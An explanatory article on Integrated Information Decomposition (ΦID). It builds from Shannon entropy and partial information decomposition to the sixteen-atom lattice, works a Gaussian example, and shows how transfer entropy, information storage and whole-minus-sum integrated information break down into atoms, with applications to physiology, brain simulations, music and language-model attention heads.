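# Integrated Information Decomposition (ΦID): what its atoms measure and how it is applied to the internal dynamics of neural networks

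## Redundant, unique and synergistic information, and the problem of several targets

Integrated Information Decomposition (ΦID) is an information-theoretic method for describing how a system of interacting parts carries information from one moment to the next. For a system of two parts, it splits the total information that the present state gives about the next state into sixteen terms. Each term specifies how the parts hold the information before the step and how they hold it afterwards, which can be in duplicate, in one part only, or only in the combination of the two. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Beyond integrated information*. Researchers have since applied it to recordings of heartbeat and breathing, simulated brain activity and the internal activity of language models.

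The sixteen terms extend an older scheme with four terms, and that scheme in turn rests on quantities that Claude Shannon defined in 1948.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

in bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.) A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has 0, and a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits.

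Now suppose that a friend looks at a fair coin under a cup and calls out the result, but gets it wrong a quarter of the time. Before the call the listener's uncertainty is 1 bit. After it the odds are three to one, and 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain. The difference, 0.19 bits, is the mutual information between the call X and the coin Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. A friend who is always right would supply the full bit, and one who guesses at random would supply nothing. Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, so it detects relationships of any shape, whereas correlation can miss nonlinear ones. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, a review by Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), gives this as one reason mutual information is widely used.

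If a second friend also calls out a result, the natural question is how much the second call adds. Conditional mutual information, I(X2;Y|X1), is the average amount that X2 reveals about Y to someone who already has X1. A second friend who merely repeats the first friend's call adds zero. The chain rule puts the pieces together:

I(X1,X2;Y) = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y|X1)

In this setting X1 and X2 are the sources and Y is the target.

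### Partial information decomposition

The chain rule gives the right total, but each of its terms mixes different kinds of information. Three small systems, each with a single fair bit as Y, illustrate this. In the first, both sources are copies of Y. In the second, X1 is constant and only X2 copies Y. In the third, X1 and X2 are independent coin flips and Y is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when the flips differ and 0 when they match. The chain rule splits the bit as 1 + 0 in the first system and 0 + 1 in the other two, even though X2 determines Y by itself in the second system and gives no information about Y without X1 in the third.

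*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010), the founding paper of partial information decomposition (PID), proposed a finer split into four terms, or atoms. Redundancy (Red) is information about the target that each source supplies on its own. Unique information (Un1 or Un2) is available from one source but not the other. Synergy (Syn) is available only from both sources together. Liardi, Down and colleagues give the example of two letters. If one holds an encrypted message and the other holds the key, the reader needs both to get the message, so the information is synergistic. If both hold the same plain text, it is redundant. A single pair of sources can supply several kinds of information at once. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a person who closes one eye and still sees colour but loses stereoscopic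 depth. Colour is therefore redundant between the eyes, and depth is synergistic.

Three equations tie the atoms to quantities that one can calculate from the probabilities:

I(X1;Y) = Red + Un1

I(X2;Y) = Red + Un2

I(X1,X2;Y) = Red + Un1 + Un2 + Syn

That makes "three equations and four unknowns", as Riedl and Rosas (2026) put it in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Shannon's theory has no fourth equation to offer. Subtracting the two single-source equations from the joint one shows what it does fix:

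Syn − Red = I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y)

The right-hand side is an older measure, interaction information, which had puzzled people because it can be negative. Williams and Beer explain that it equals synergy minus redundancy, so it is negative when redundancy is larger. A value of zero can mean that a system has neither, or that it has equal amounts of both.

| System | I(X1;Y) | I(X2;Y) | I(X1,X2;Y) | Syn − Red |
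|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources copy Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Only X2 copies Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y is the XOR of X1 and X2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Y is the pair (X1, X2), independent bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For three of these systems, requiring that no atom be negative is enough to determine the atoms. In the XOR case, neither source alone provides any information about Y, so redundancy and both unique terms are zero and the whole bit is synergy. When both sources copy Y, redundancy must be 1 bit, since any smaller value would make synergy negative. The two-bit copy in the last row remains undetermined, because its equations hold for any redundancy r between 0 and 1, with r bits of synergy and 1 − r bits unique to each source.

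So a PID needs an additional definition, usually a rule for calculating redundancy. Williams and Beer's rule takes, for each outcome of the target, the smallest amount of information that any source gives about that outcome, and averages these minimums. For the two-bit copy, it gives r = 1, a full bit of redundancy, even though the two coins are independent. Critics soon objected that the rule compares how much information the sources give but ignores whether it is the same information. Liardi, Down and colleagues count at least 19 approaches proposed since then, with no consensus. Several of the properties that researchers wanted from a redundancy rule are mutually incompatible.

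The most commonly used rule is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets Red to the smaller of I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y). Riedl and Rosas note that it is canonical for Gaussian variables and can serve as an upper bound on redundancy elsewhere. The subtraction above shows that the data fix the difference between synergy and redundancy, so a rule that raises one must raise the other by the same amount. MMI therefore gives the highest redundancy and synergy that non-negative atoms allow.

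### Systems that change over time

So far there has been one target. In a system that evolves, the parts are the sources at one moment, and the same parts are what one wants to predict at the next. Write X1 and X2 for the present states of two parts and X1′ and X2′ for their states one step later. The time-delayed mutual information (TDMI) is the mutual information between the whole present and the whole next state:

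TDMI = I(X1,X2; X1′,X2′)

It captures everything that passes from past to future if the system is Markovian, meaning that the next state depends only on the present state. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* that a single step may miss important phenomena in other systems.

Neural networks can supply such a series of states. A neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units, whose outputs for a given input are called activations. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector of activations that it recomputes at each step from the previous hidden state and the new item. A transformer, the design behind current large language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector and passes the vectors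 through a stack of layers, or blocks, each containing several attention heads. A head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and adds a weighted mixture of their content to the current token's vector. These intermediate vectors are also called hidden states.

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) treats attention heads as the parts of the system and measures each head's activation while the model generates 100 tokens, with each token as one time step. Because a head can attend to tokens well before the previous one, a pair of heads is not necessarily Markovian.

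The choice of parts also affects the answer. The two coins in the XOR system can instead be described by X1 and a new variable that records whether they differ. This new variable equals Y, so the bit of synergy becomes a bit of unique information, though the coins are the same. In *Greater than the parts*, Mediano and colleagues defend this as what one should expect from a theory about wholes and parts. A claim of synergy in a network is therefore always relative to the units the researcher chose.

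### Where the information goes

To apply PID to a changing system, we can take the present states of its two parts as sources and their joint next state as the target. This splits the TDMI into four atoms, but it treats the parts' next states as a single variable, even though the parts are still distinct.

Suppose two systems each have two parts that hold independent random bits. In the first system, each part keeps its own bit, while in the second, the parts swap bits at every step. The first stores information and the second exchanges it, yet both have a TDMI of 2 bits. In PID, the swap only relabels the joint future from (X1, X2) to (X2, X1). Both systems are versions of the two-bit copy, so any rule that depends on the probabilities and not on the names of the outcomes will give them the same four atoms. Running the decomposition backwards, with the two future states as sources and the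 joint past as target, separates the parts in the future but merges them in the past, and the two systems again have identical atoms.

ΦID pairs each of the four past types with each of the four future types, giving a four-by-four table of atoms written past→future. Forward PID gives only the row totals of this table and backward PID only the column totals, while ΦID gives the individual cells. Under a rule that assigns no redundancy to independent bits, the system that keeps its bits has one bit in Un1→Un1 and one in Un2→Un2, and the system that swaps them has one in Un1→Un2 and one in Un2→Un1. If the first part takes on the XOR of both parts' previous values and the second part becomes a fresh coin flip, the information is in Syn→Un1. ΦID still has too few equations, with 15 for 16 unknowns. The missing condition is a double-redundancy function, a rule for how much information is common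 to both parts before the step and visible in both afterwards.

The framework first appeared in a 2019 preprint with five authors, which already contained the sixteen atoms and presented them as a union of the forward and backward decompositions. In September 2021 the group, now with Andrea Luppi and Daniel Bor, released a rewritten version, *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. It called the total TDMI instead of "excess entropy", adopted the Red, Un and Syn notation, and tested the method on heart and breathing recordings and on a simulation of whole-brain activity. PNAS published the paper on 22 September 2025. For that version Mediano and colleagues added an analysis of 1,053 datasets from biological, physical, social and synthetic systems. They also weakened one of the two axioms on the double-redundancy function. The preprint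 required that redundancy never fall as one moves up the ordering of sources and targets, while the published paper requires only that it stay the same when one adds a source or target that contains another already on the list.

Work on the missing condition continues in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation* (Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano, 2026), which defines synergy through distances between probability distributions and combines that definition with ΦID for systems with several inputs and outputs. Liardi et al. object that existing decompositions "remain underdetermined" and that the choice among competing measures rests on axioms or operational arguments rather than on the structure of the system under study.

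## How the sixteen atoms are defined and calculated

ΦID calculates its atoms indirectly. It first assigns values to sixteen overlapping quantities, each of which is one atom or a sum of several, and then subtracts the overlaps. Nine of these quantities are ordinary mutual informations, which can be calculated directly from the probabilities. The other seven require a definition of redundancy. PID uses the same method with four quantities, so it is a convenient place to start.

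### The lattice for one target

Information about a target Y can come from X1, from X2, or from both together. In Williams and Beer's notation, these groups of sources are {1}, {2} and {12}. A list of groups stands for the information that every group on the list supplies by itself. The list {1}{2} therefore stands for redundancy, the information available from either X1 or X2 alone.

Some lists contain an unnecessary entry. *DIPHINE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list with both {1} and {12}. If X1 is enough by itself, then X1 and X2 together are also enough, so {12} adds nothing. Dropping such lists leaves four: {1}{2}, {1}, {2} and {12}. Mathematicians call these lists antichains, meaning that no group on a list contains another.

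The four lists have an order. A list α comes below a list β, or equals it, if every group in β contains some group in α:

α ⪯ β if for every b in β there is an a in α with a ⊆ b

This puts {1}{2} at the bottom, {1} and {2} side by side above it, and {12} at the top. Information low in the order is available in more ways or from fewer sources. The order is a lattice, which means that every pair of elements has a highest element at or below both and a lowest element at or above both. For {1} and {2}, these are {1}{2} and {12}.

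Each node of the lattice has a value, I∩, which measures all the information about Y that is available in the way the list describes. The value at {1} is all the information X1 supplies, including any that X2 also supplies. The values at {1}, {2} and {12} are the three mutual informations in the PID equations, and the value at {1}{2} is Red.

Every value is a running total of the atom at that node and all the atoms below it. Möbius inversion is the general procedure for getting the separate items back from running totals on an ordered set. On an ordinary list of numbers it is plain subtraction: running totals of 3, 5 and 9 come from items of 3, 2 and 4. A lattice branches, so subtraction can remove the same item twice, and the inversion has to put it back:

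Syn = I∩{12} − I∩{1} − I∩{2} + I∩{1}{2}

Here the values at {1} and {2} both include the redundancy, so subtracting them removes it twice, and the last term adds it back once. The coefficients +1, −1, −1 and +1 are values of the lattice's Möbius function. They depend only on the order of the nodes, so they are the same for every system and every redundancy rule.

### The product lattice

ΦID uses one copy of this lattice for the present states of the parts and a second copy for their next states. Each node is a pair α→β, where α is a list of groups of present states and β is a list of groups of next states. Its value, I∩(α→β), is the information that is common to all the groups in α and can also be found in each group in β. For instance, the value at {1}{2}→{12} is the same information about the joint next state that X1 and X2 each provide on their own.

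Four lists on each side make sixteen nodes. One node is below another if it is below or equal on both sides:

α→β ⪯ α′→β′ if and only if α ⪯ α′ and β ⪯ β′

Mediano and colleagues prove in the supplement to their 2021 version that the product is also a lattice. For any two atoms, they find the highest atom below both and the lowest atom above both by working out each side of the arrow separately and then pairing the results. For example, neither {1}→{1}{2} nor {1}{2}→{1} is below the other. The highest atom below both is {1}{2}→{1}{2}, and the lowest atom above both is {1}→{1}.

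As before, each value is the sum of the atoms at and below its node. The value at {1}→{2} is the mutual information between the first part now and the second part next, and it contains four atoms:

I(X1;X2′) = Red→Red + Red→Un2 + Un1→Red + Un1→Un2

The value at {12}→{2} contains eight atoms, and the value at the top, {12}→{12}, contains all sixteen. That top value is the TDMI.

### Two axioms and one missing value

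Two axioms constrain the double-redundancy function. The first, compatibility, requires it to agree with older quantities wherever these apply. If a node has a single group on each side, its value is the mutual information between the two groups. If it has two groups on one side and one on the other, its value is the PID redundancy of the two groups about the single one. For example, the value at {1}→{1}{2} is the redundancy between X1′ and X2′ about X1.

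Under the second axiom, subset equality, adding a group that contains another group already on the list does not change the value. So {1}{12}→{2} has the same value as {1}→{2}. This is the ΦID version of the argument used above to remove superfluous lists, and it ensures that the sixteen nodes cover every case.

We can now count how many values the axioms settle.

| Type of node | Number of nodes | Value |
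|---|---|---|
| One group on each side | 9 | Mutual information |
| {1}{2} on the left, one group on the right | 3 | PID redundancy of the present parts |
| One group on the left, {1}{2} on the right | 3 | PID redundancy of the next-state parts |
| {1}{2}→{1}{2} | 1 | Not settled by the axioms |

Given a PID redundancy rule, choosing an expression for Red→Red determines the other fifteen atoms. Mediano and colleagues call this result "15-for-free". Shannon's theory supplies only the nine mutual informations, so seven of the sixteen values depend on the chosen definition of redundancy. According to the 2021 supplement, one could equally well start from a definition of unique information or synergy and solve for the rest.

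Möbius inversion then turns the sixteen values into atoms, starting from the bottom of the lattice and working up:

atom(α→β) = I∩(α→β) − (sum of all atoms strictly below α→β)

There is also a direct formula, because the Möbius function of a product lattice is the product of the Möbius functions of its two sides. To get Un1→Un2, we multiply the coefficients for Un1 on the left (+1 at {1}, −1 at {1}{2}) by those for Un2 on the right (+1 at {2}, −1 at {1}{2}):

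Un1→Un2 = I(X1;X2′) − I∩({1}{2}→{2}) − I∩({1}→{1}{2}) + I∩({1}{2}→{1}{2})

In words, we start with everything that X1 tells us about X2′, subtract the part that X2 also tells us, subtract the part that is also present in X1′, and add back the part that we subtracted twice. The formula for Syn→Syn is the longest and uses all sixteen values, eight with a plus sign and eight with a minus sign. The value at {1}{2}→{1}{2} appears in the formula for every atom, always with a coefficient of +1 or −1. Raising that value while holding the other fifteen fixed raises eight atoms and lowers the other eight, all by the same amount.

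### The minimum mutual information rule

MMI completes the calculation in the simplest way. In PID it sets the redundancy to the smaller of two mutual informations. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues write the ΦID extension as a single formula for all sixteen nodes:

I∩(α→β) = the smallest I(a;b) over all groups a in α and b in β

The candidates come from nine mutual informations, one for each choice of X1, X2 or the pair on the left and X1′, X2′ or the pair on the right. A node with one group on each side has only one candidate. At the bottom node there are four candidates:

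Red→Red = min{ I(X1;X1′), I(X1;X2′), I(X2;X1′), I(X2;X2′) }

Including the other five mutual informations would not change this minimum, since adding a variable to either side never reduces mutual information.

The rule is practical because it requires only the nine mutual informations. However, it compares amounts of information without checking whether two parts supply the same information. It can also produce negative atoms, and rival rules such as common change in surprisal (CCS) can give different values for the same system.

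### Six modes of information dynamics

The lattice has sixteen nodes, but the atoms fall into a smaller number of types. Mediano and colleagues sort them into six modes.

| Mode | Atoms | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Red→Red, Un1→Un1, Un2→Un2, Syn→Syn | The information stays in both parts, in one part, or in their combination |
| Copy | Un1→Red, Un2→Red | One part has the information, and then both do |
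| Transfer | Un1→Un2, Un2→Un1 | The information moves from one part to the other |
| Erasure | Red→Un1, Red→Un2 | Both parts have the information, and then only one does |
| Downward causation | Syn→Un1, Syn→Un2, Syn→Red | The combination of the parts predicts what individual parts do next |
| Upward causation | Un1→Syn, Un2→Syn, Red→Syn | Individual parts predict what the combination does next |

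The 2021 supplement gives a recipe for a system with exactly one bit in any chosen atom, which helps show what the labels mean. The recipe starts with a fair coin flip, w. The current state holds w redundantly if both parts equal w. It holds w uniquely in the first part if X1 equals w and X2 is a separate coin flip. It holds w synergistically if the two parts are random bits that match when w is 0 and differ when w is 1. The next state encodes the same w, using whichever of these methods the right-hand side of the atom requires.

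For Un1→Red, the first part holds w before the step and both parts hold a copy of it afterwards. For Un1→Syn, the first part again holds w before the step, but afterwards the two parts are random bits that differ exactly when w was 1. Each new bit alone gives no information about w, but the two together determine it, which is the simplest form of upward causation.

Syn→Syn may be the least familiar of the sixteen atoms. An example is a system of two bits in which each bit is random, but whether they match persists from step to step. From (0,1), the next state is (0,1) or (1,0) with equal probability, and from (0,0) it is (0,0) or (1,1). Of the nine mutual informations, only the one between the whole present state and the whole next state is nonzero, at 1 bit. Mediano and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported synergistic storage or upward causation before. Earlier methods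 could handle a joint target, but they could not distinguish an effect on the combination from an effect on its members.

Mediano and colleagues prove that the recipe works for any decomposition that meets three conditions: double redundancy is never negative, values never fall moving up the lattice, and the redundancy of two sources never exceeds what either supplies alone. Some of the systems in the recipe describe only one step. In the copy example, the two parts are independent before the step and identical after it, so the system cannot be in a steady state. For systems that run over time, the published paper uses the stationary distribution, in which each state's probability stays the same from step to step.

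Playing a recording backwards, as Luppi, Rosas and colleagues (2023) do in *Information decomposition reveals hidden high-order contributions to temporal irreversibility*, also shows how the modes relate. Copy becomes erasure, transfer changes direction, upward causation becomes downward causation, and the four storage atoms stay the same. Because mutual information is symmetric, the TDMI is the same in both directions, so a researcher cannot tell from the TDMI alone which way the recording is running.

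Luppi and colleagues used these differences to measure how irreversible a system is. They simulated human brain activity with a model in which a single parameter controls how strongly the regions are coupled. Above a critical value of this parameter, activity in the model rises sharply. All three kinds of asymmetry (copy against erasure, one direction of transfer against the other, and upward against downward causation) peaked near that value. Only the asymmetry between upward and downward causation clearly distinguished activity below the critical value from activity above it, averaging 0.0038 below and 0.0162 above. So the modes can reveal differences that comparing part with part would miss, at least in a simulation where the researchers control the coupling.

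Two of the labels contain the word "causation", but how causally the atoms can be read depends on the source of ΦID's input, a joint probability distribution of present and next states. Mediano and colleagues explain that with purely observational data the atoms concern prediction, in the sense of Granger causality, where one variable counts as a cause of another if it helps to forecast it. The atoms can be given a stronger causal reading if an experimenter sets the present states and the system meets the standard assumptions of causal modelling. Without such an intervention, Syn→Un1 means that the pair of present states helps to predict the first part's next state, and something outside the system may be driving both the present states and the next one.

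The atoms' values also depend on the distribution of present states. The XOR system has one bit in Syn→Un1 when its inputs are independent coin flips. If the two inputs always match, the output is always 0, so there is no information to decompose.

### A worked example

The next example has continuous variables and runs over time. Each part's next value is 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus fresh noise:

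X1′ = 0.4(X1 + X2) + ε1

X2′ = 0.4(X1 + X2) + ε2

The example system is X(t+1) = A X(t) + noise, with all four entries of A equal to 0.4. The noise terms ε1 and ε2 are Gaussian with variance 1, independent of each other and of everything earlier. Mediano and colleagues use this system to study noise that is correlated between its parts, but the figures below are for independent noise. They are in nats and were calculated directly from the definitions above, not taken from a published table.

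**Covariances.** In the steady state both parts have the same variance v, and they have a covariance k with each other. The variance of their sum is 2v + 2k. Multiplying the sum by 0.4 multiplies its variance by 0.16, so

v = 0.16(2v + 2k) + 1

k = 0.16(2v + 2k)

The extra 1 in the first line is the variance of each part's own noise. The second line has no such term because the two noises are independent. Subtracting the second line from the first gives v = k + 1. Substituting this into the second line gives k = 0.64k + 0.32, so k = 0.889 and v = 1.889. In matrix form, the two equations are Σ = AΣAᵀ + I. This is a discrete Lyapunov equation, which software also solves for larger systems.

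We also need the covariance between each present value (X1, X2) and each next value (X1′, X2′). It is 0.4(v + k) = 1.111 for all four pairs, because both next values depend on the same sum, in which X1 and X2 are interchangeable.

For two Gaussian variables with correlation r, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − r²). Here r = 1.111/1.889 = 0.588, so each of the four mutual information terms between one past variable and one future variable is 0.212.

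If we know both present values, the only uncertainty left in X1′ comes from its noise, so the variance of X1′ falls from 1.889 to 1. The mutual information between the two present values and X1′ is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of these variances, ½ ln 1.889 = 0.318. The same holds for X2′. The mutual information between a single present value and the pair of next values is also 0.318, because this system's covariances are the same forwards and backwards in time.

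For the whole system, we use the determinant of the covariance matrix in place of the variance. For the next state, this determinant is v² − k² = 2.778. Once the present state is known, only the two independent noises remain, and the determinant is 1. The TDMI is therefore ½ ln 2.778 = 0.511.

**Values on the lattice.** MMI now fills in all sixteen nodes. Rows are the present side and columns the next side.

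| I∩ | {1}{2} | {1} | {2} | {12} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **{1}{2}** | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.318 |
| **{1}** | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.318 |
| **{2}** | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.318 |
| **{12}** | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.511 |

The bottom node gives the first atom, Red→Red = 0.212. The value at {1}{2}→{1} is also 0.212, and Red→Red accounts for all of it, so Red→Un1 is zero. The other atoms between redundant and unique information, and those between unique and unique information, are zero for the same reason. The value at {1}{2}→{12} is 0.318, which leaves 0.318 − 0.212 = 0.106 for Red→Syn, and {12}→{1}{2} likewise gives 0.106 for Syn→Red. Red→Red and Red→Syn add up to the full 0.318 at the nodes from one part to the pair, as do Red→Red and Syn→Red at the nodes from the pair to one part, so every atom that combines unique with synergistic information is zero. Subtracting the three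 nonzero atoms from the 0.511 at the top node gives Syn→Syn = 0.511 − 0.212 − 0.106 − 0.106 = 0.087.

| Atom | →Red | →Un1 | →Un2 | →Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0.212 | 0 | 0 | 0.106 |
| **Un1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Un2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Syn** | 0.106 | 0 | 0 | 0.087 |

The values in the table sum to 0.511 nats, as they must. Storage accounts for about 0.30 nats, and upward and downward causation account for 0.106 nats each.

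The numbers follow from the sum X1 + X2, which is the only feature of the present that affects the future. Either present value alone gives a rough estimate of the sum, and either next value alone gives a rough record of it. Red→Red is the information that either present value alone provides about either next value alone. Seeing both present values gives the sum exactly, which improves the prediction of each next value and accounts for Syn→Red. Seeing both next values averages out some of the noise, which accounts for Red→Syn. Syn→Syn is the further gain from seeing both parts at both times. The unique terms are zero because the parts are interchangeable and MMI counts equal amounts of information as shared.

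This system only adds its parts and contains nothing like an XOR, yet more than half of the TDMI involves synergy before the step, after it, or both. Mediano and colleagues warn against inferring a complicated mechanism from this kind of result. Their atoms describe the statistics of a system's behaviour, and earlier work they cite found high-order behaviour in systems whose mechanisms involve no high-order interactions. A positive Syn→Syn value is therefore not, by itself, evidence that some component computes a joint function of the parts other than a sum.

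The calculation was short because we could derive the covariances from the system's equations. With recorded data, a researcher has to estimate the nine mutual informations from samples, and errors in those estimates cause errors in the atoms.

### More than two parts

The definitions work for any number of parts, but the number of atoms quickly becomes unmanageable. With three parts, the new lists include {12}{3}, for information available from the first two parts together and also from the third alone, and {12}{13}{23}, for information available from any two of the three parts together. There are 18 lists for three parts, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. ΦID pairs every list with every list, so the number of atoms is the square of the number of lists.

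| Parts | Lists on each side | ΦID atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 18 | 324 |
| 4 | 166 | 27,556 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 57,441,241 |

Until recently, the inversion limited the size of the systems that could be decomposed. The usual software built all the lists, worked out their order, and then solved for the atoms one by one from the bottom up. According to *The Fast Möbius Transform* (Jansma, Mediano and Rosas, 2024), this was feasible in practice for up to three sources in PID and two parts in ΦID.

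Their improvement is a closed formula for the Möbius function. It rests on Garrett Birkhoff's theorem that any finite distributive lattice (a lattice whose two operations obey the same distributive laws as union and intersection) can be represented as a family of sets ordered by inclusion. In that form, the coefficient linking two nodes depends only on the elements by which their sets differ. If none of these elements is below another, the coefficient is +1 when their number is even and −1 when it is odd. If one is below another, the coefficient is 0. Software can therefore calculate each coefficient without working through all the nodes in between.

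These coefficients do not depend on the data, so researchers need to calculate them only once. For five sources, the calculation took less than an hour on a standard laptop, and the coefficients take up less than 400 kilobytes because only about 0.5% of them are non-zero. Researchers can then calculate the atoms for a new dataset with a matrix multiplication. For ΦID with four parts, calculating the full set of coefficients from the PID ones with the product rule takes under 20 milliseconds.

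Jansma and colleagues applied the four-part version to Baroque music. The systems were the four voices of Bach's chorales and the four string parts of works by Corelli, and each change of chord was a time step. Bach's chorales had more upward and downward causation than Corelli's works, and the other modes did not differ significantly. To get this result, they had to reduce 27,556 atoms to six averages of absolute values. The six modes also sort the atoms less neatly than they do for two parts, because some atoms belong to more than one mode and others to none. If soprano, alto and tenor together predict the next note of the bass, that is both transfer and downward causation. Information that is redundant between soprano and alto before the step and between tenor and bass after it belongs to no mode.

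The faster inversion still requires a redundancy value for every node in the lattice, and with six sources PID alone has about 7.8 million nodes. Jansma and colleagues estimate that the coefficients would then take up more than 400 gigabytes, and they conclude that full decompositions beyond five variables remain difficult however efficient the inversion is. Calculating a single atom is sometimes feasible. For six sources, the highest synergy atom in PID, which is the information that requires all the sources at once, needs only 64 redundancy values. The formula also does not help in choosing a redundancy rule.

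The size of the lattice depends on the number of parts, not on how many variables each part contains. A researcher with hundreds of units can therefore divide them into two large blocks and still have sixteen atoms, but must then estimate mutual information between high-dimensional variables. The researcher can instead analyze the units two at a time, as Luppi and colleagues do with brain regions. This is much easier, but it misses any synergy that needs three or more units. If one unit's next state is the XOR of three independent bits and the other units' next states are independent coin flips, every pair of units has a TDMI of zero, although the three bits together determine that next state completely.

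## What transfer entropy, information storage and ΦR are made of

Before ΦID, researchers had separate measures of how the parts of a system keep information (active information storage), how they pass it to each other (transfer entropy), and how far the system works as a whole (integrated information). In ΦID, the first two are sums of atoms, and the two sums overlap. A common measure of integrated information is also made of atoms, but one of them is subtracted, so the measure can be negative.

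### Storage and transfer

The active information storage (AIS) of a part is the mutual information between its present state and its own next state:

AIS(X1) = I(X1;X1′)

This is the value at the node {1}→{1}, so it contains the four atoms at or below that node:

AIS(X1) = Red→Red + Red→Un1 + Un1→Red + Un1→Un1

In all four atoms, the first part has the information both before and after the step. The atoms differ in whether the second part also has it at each time.

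Transfer entropy (TE) measures how much the present state of one part improves the prediction of another part's next state, for someone who already knows that other part's present state:

TE(1→2) = I(X1;X2′|X2)

Transfer entropy conditions on X2 to leave out what X2's current value already predicts about its next value. For example, one thermometer's reading predicts the next reading of another in the same garden quite well, but most of that prediction is already available from the second thermometer's own current reading. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues credit transfer entropy to Schreiber (2000) and active information storage to Lizier and colleagues (2012).

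To find the atoms of transfer entropy, we can use the chain rule to write it as a difference:

TE(1→2) = I(X1,X2;X2′) − I(X2;X2′)

The first term contains the eight atoms that end in Red or Un2. The second term removes the four of these that also start in Red or Un2. The remaining four start in Un1 or Syn:

TE(1→2) = Un1→Un2 + Un1→Red + Syn→Un2 + Syn→Red

Both decompositions follow from the lattice alone, so they hold for every redundancy rule. The rule only affects how large each atom is.

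Mediano and colleagues regard Un1→Un2 as the only "genuine" transfer among the four. Un1→Red is copying, and in the two synergistic atoms the information was never in the first part alone. For example, if the two parts' current states are independent coin flips and the second part's next state is their XOR, TE(1→2) is 1 bit.

Recordings of the heart and breathing show that this matters in practice. Breathing affects heart rate, and earlier studies had measured the effect with transfer entropy. Mediano and colleagues used data from 40 healthy people watching *Fantasia*, and compared the intervals between heartbeats with the volume of air in each breath. As expected, transfer entropy was higher from breath to heart than from heart to breath. Most of the difference came from the atom in which both signals together predict the next heartbeat interval (Syn→Un). The pure transfer atom did not differ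 significantly between the two directions. Un→Red was higher from heart to breath, meaning that more information unique to the heart became shared with the breath than the reverse. This smaller effect can't be seen in the total transfer entropy because the synergistic atom outweighs it.

### The atom that storage and transfer share

Un1→Red appears in both lists. If the first part copies a random bit to the second and also keeps it, its storage and the transfer entropy are each 1 bit, even though the whole system carries only 1 bit from present to future. Conditioning on the target's present removes only what the target already had, so the transfer entropy still includes information that the source also keeps.

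If many systems duplicate information, storage and transfer will be correlated for that reason alone, yet researchers often compare the two measures within a system as if they were independent. Mediano and colleagues tested this on the 1,053 datasets assembled by Cliff and colleagues, each with 5 to 40 variables and up to 2,000 observations. They decomposed every pair of variables, using formulas for Gaussian variables and the MMI rule, and obtained one storage value and one transfer value per variable. They then correlated storage with transfer across the variables of each dataset.

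The correlation between information storage and transfer averaged 0.17. Controlling for Un1→Red with partial correlation reduced the average to −0.001 and lowered the correlation in 83% of the datasets, in one case from 0.50 to −0.02. Without this control, one might have concluded that variables that store more information also tend to transmit more.

The average correlation was only 0.17 before the adjustment, and individual datasets varied widely around the near-zero average after it. Some still had clearly positive or negative correlations, so storage and transfer can be related for other reasons. The group obtained the same pattern with CCS, so the finding does not depend on MMI alone. PID could not have produced this finding, because it separates the synergistic part of transfer entropy from the rest but leaves Un1→Un2 and Un1→Red mixed together.

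### Whole-minus-sum integrated information

Measures of integrated information try to quantify how much a system's behaviour over time depends on the interaction of its parts. They come from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that grew out of work by Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman. Balduzzi and Tononi proposed an early measure in 2008, and Barrett and Seth adapted it to recorded time series in 2011. For two parts, the adapted version is

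ΦWMS = I(X1,X2;X1′,X2′) − I(X1;X1′) − I(X2;X2′)

WMS ("whole minus sum") is the TDMI minus the storage of each part. It is zero if the parts never interact and are independent of each other.

A system with more than two units must first be divided into parts. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which is to find the division into two subsystems that loses the least information. A system with two units can be divided in only one way, so no search is needed.

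The table below compares six systems of two bits. Any bit the rule does not fix is set by an independent fair coin flip. Each system has a TDMI of 1 bit, all of it in a single atom. The first three examples come from Mediano and colleagues, and the other three follow their recipe for single-atom systems.

| System | AIS of part 1, part 2 | TE 1→2, 2→1 | ΦWMS | Atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: the second part takes the first part's bit | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | Un1→Un2 |
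| Downward XOR: the first part takes the XOR of both bits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | Syn→Un1 |
| Parity-preserving: the bits are random, but whether they match persists | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | Syn→Syn |
| Duplication: both parts take the first part's bit | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | Un1→Red |
| Shared XOR: both parts take the XOR of both bits | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | Syn→Red |
| Shared bit: both parts hold the same bit and keep it | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1 | Red→Red |

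The first three systems all have a ΦWMS of 1, so the measure treats them as equally integrated and cannot distinguish between them. But the first moves a bit from one place to another, the second computes a function of two bits, and the third preserves a relationship between two bits while scrambling the bits themselves.

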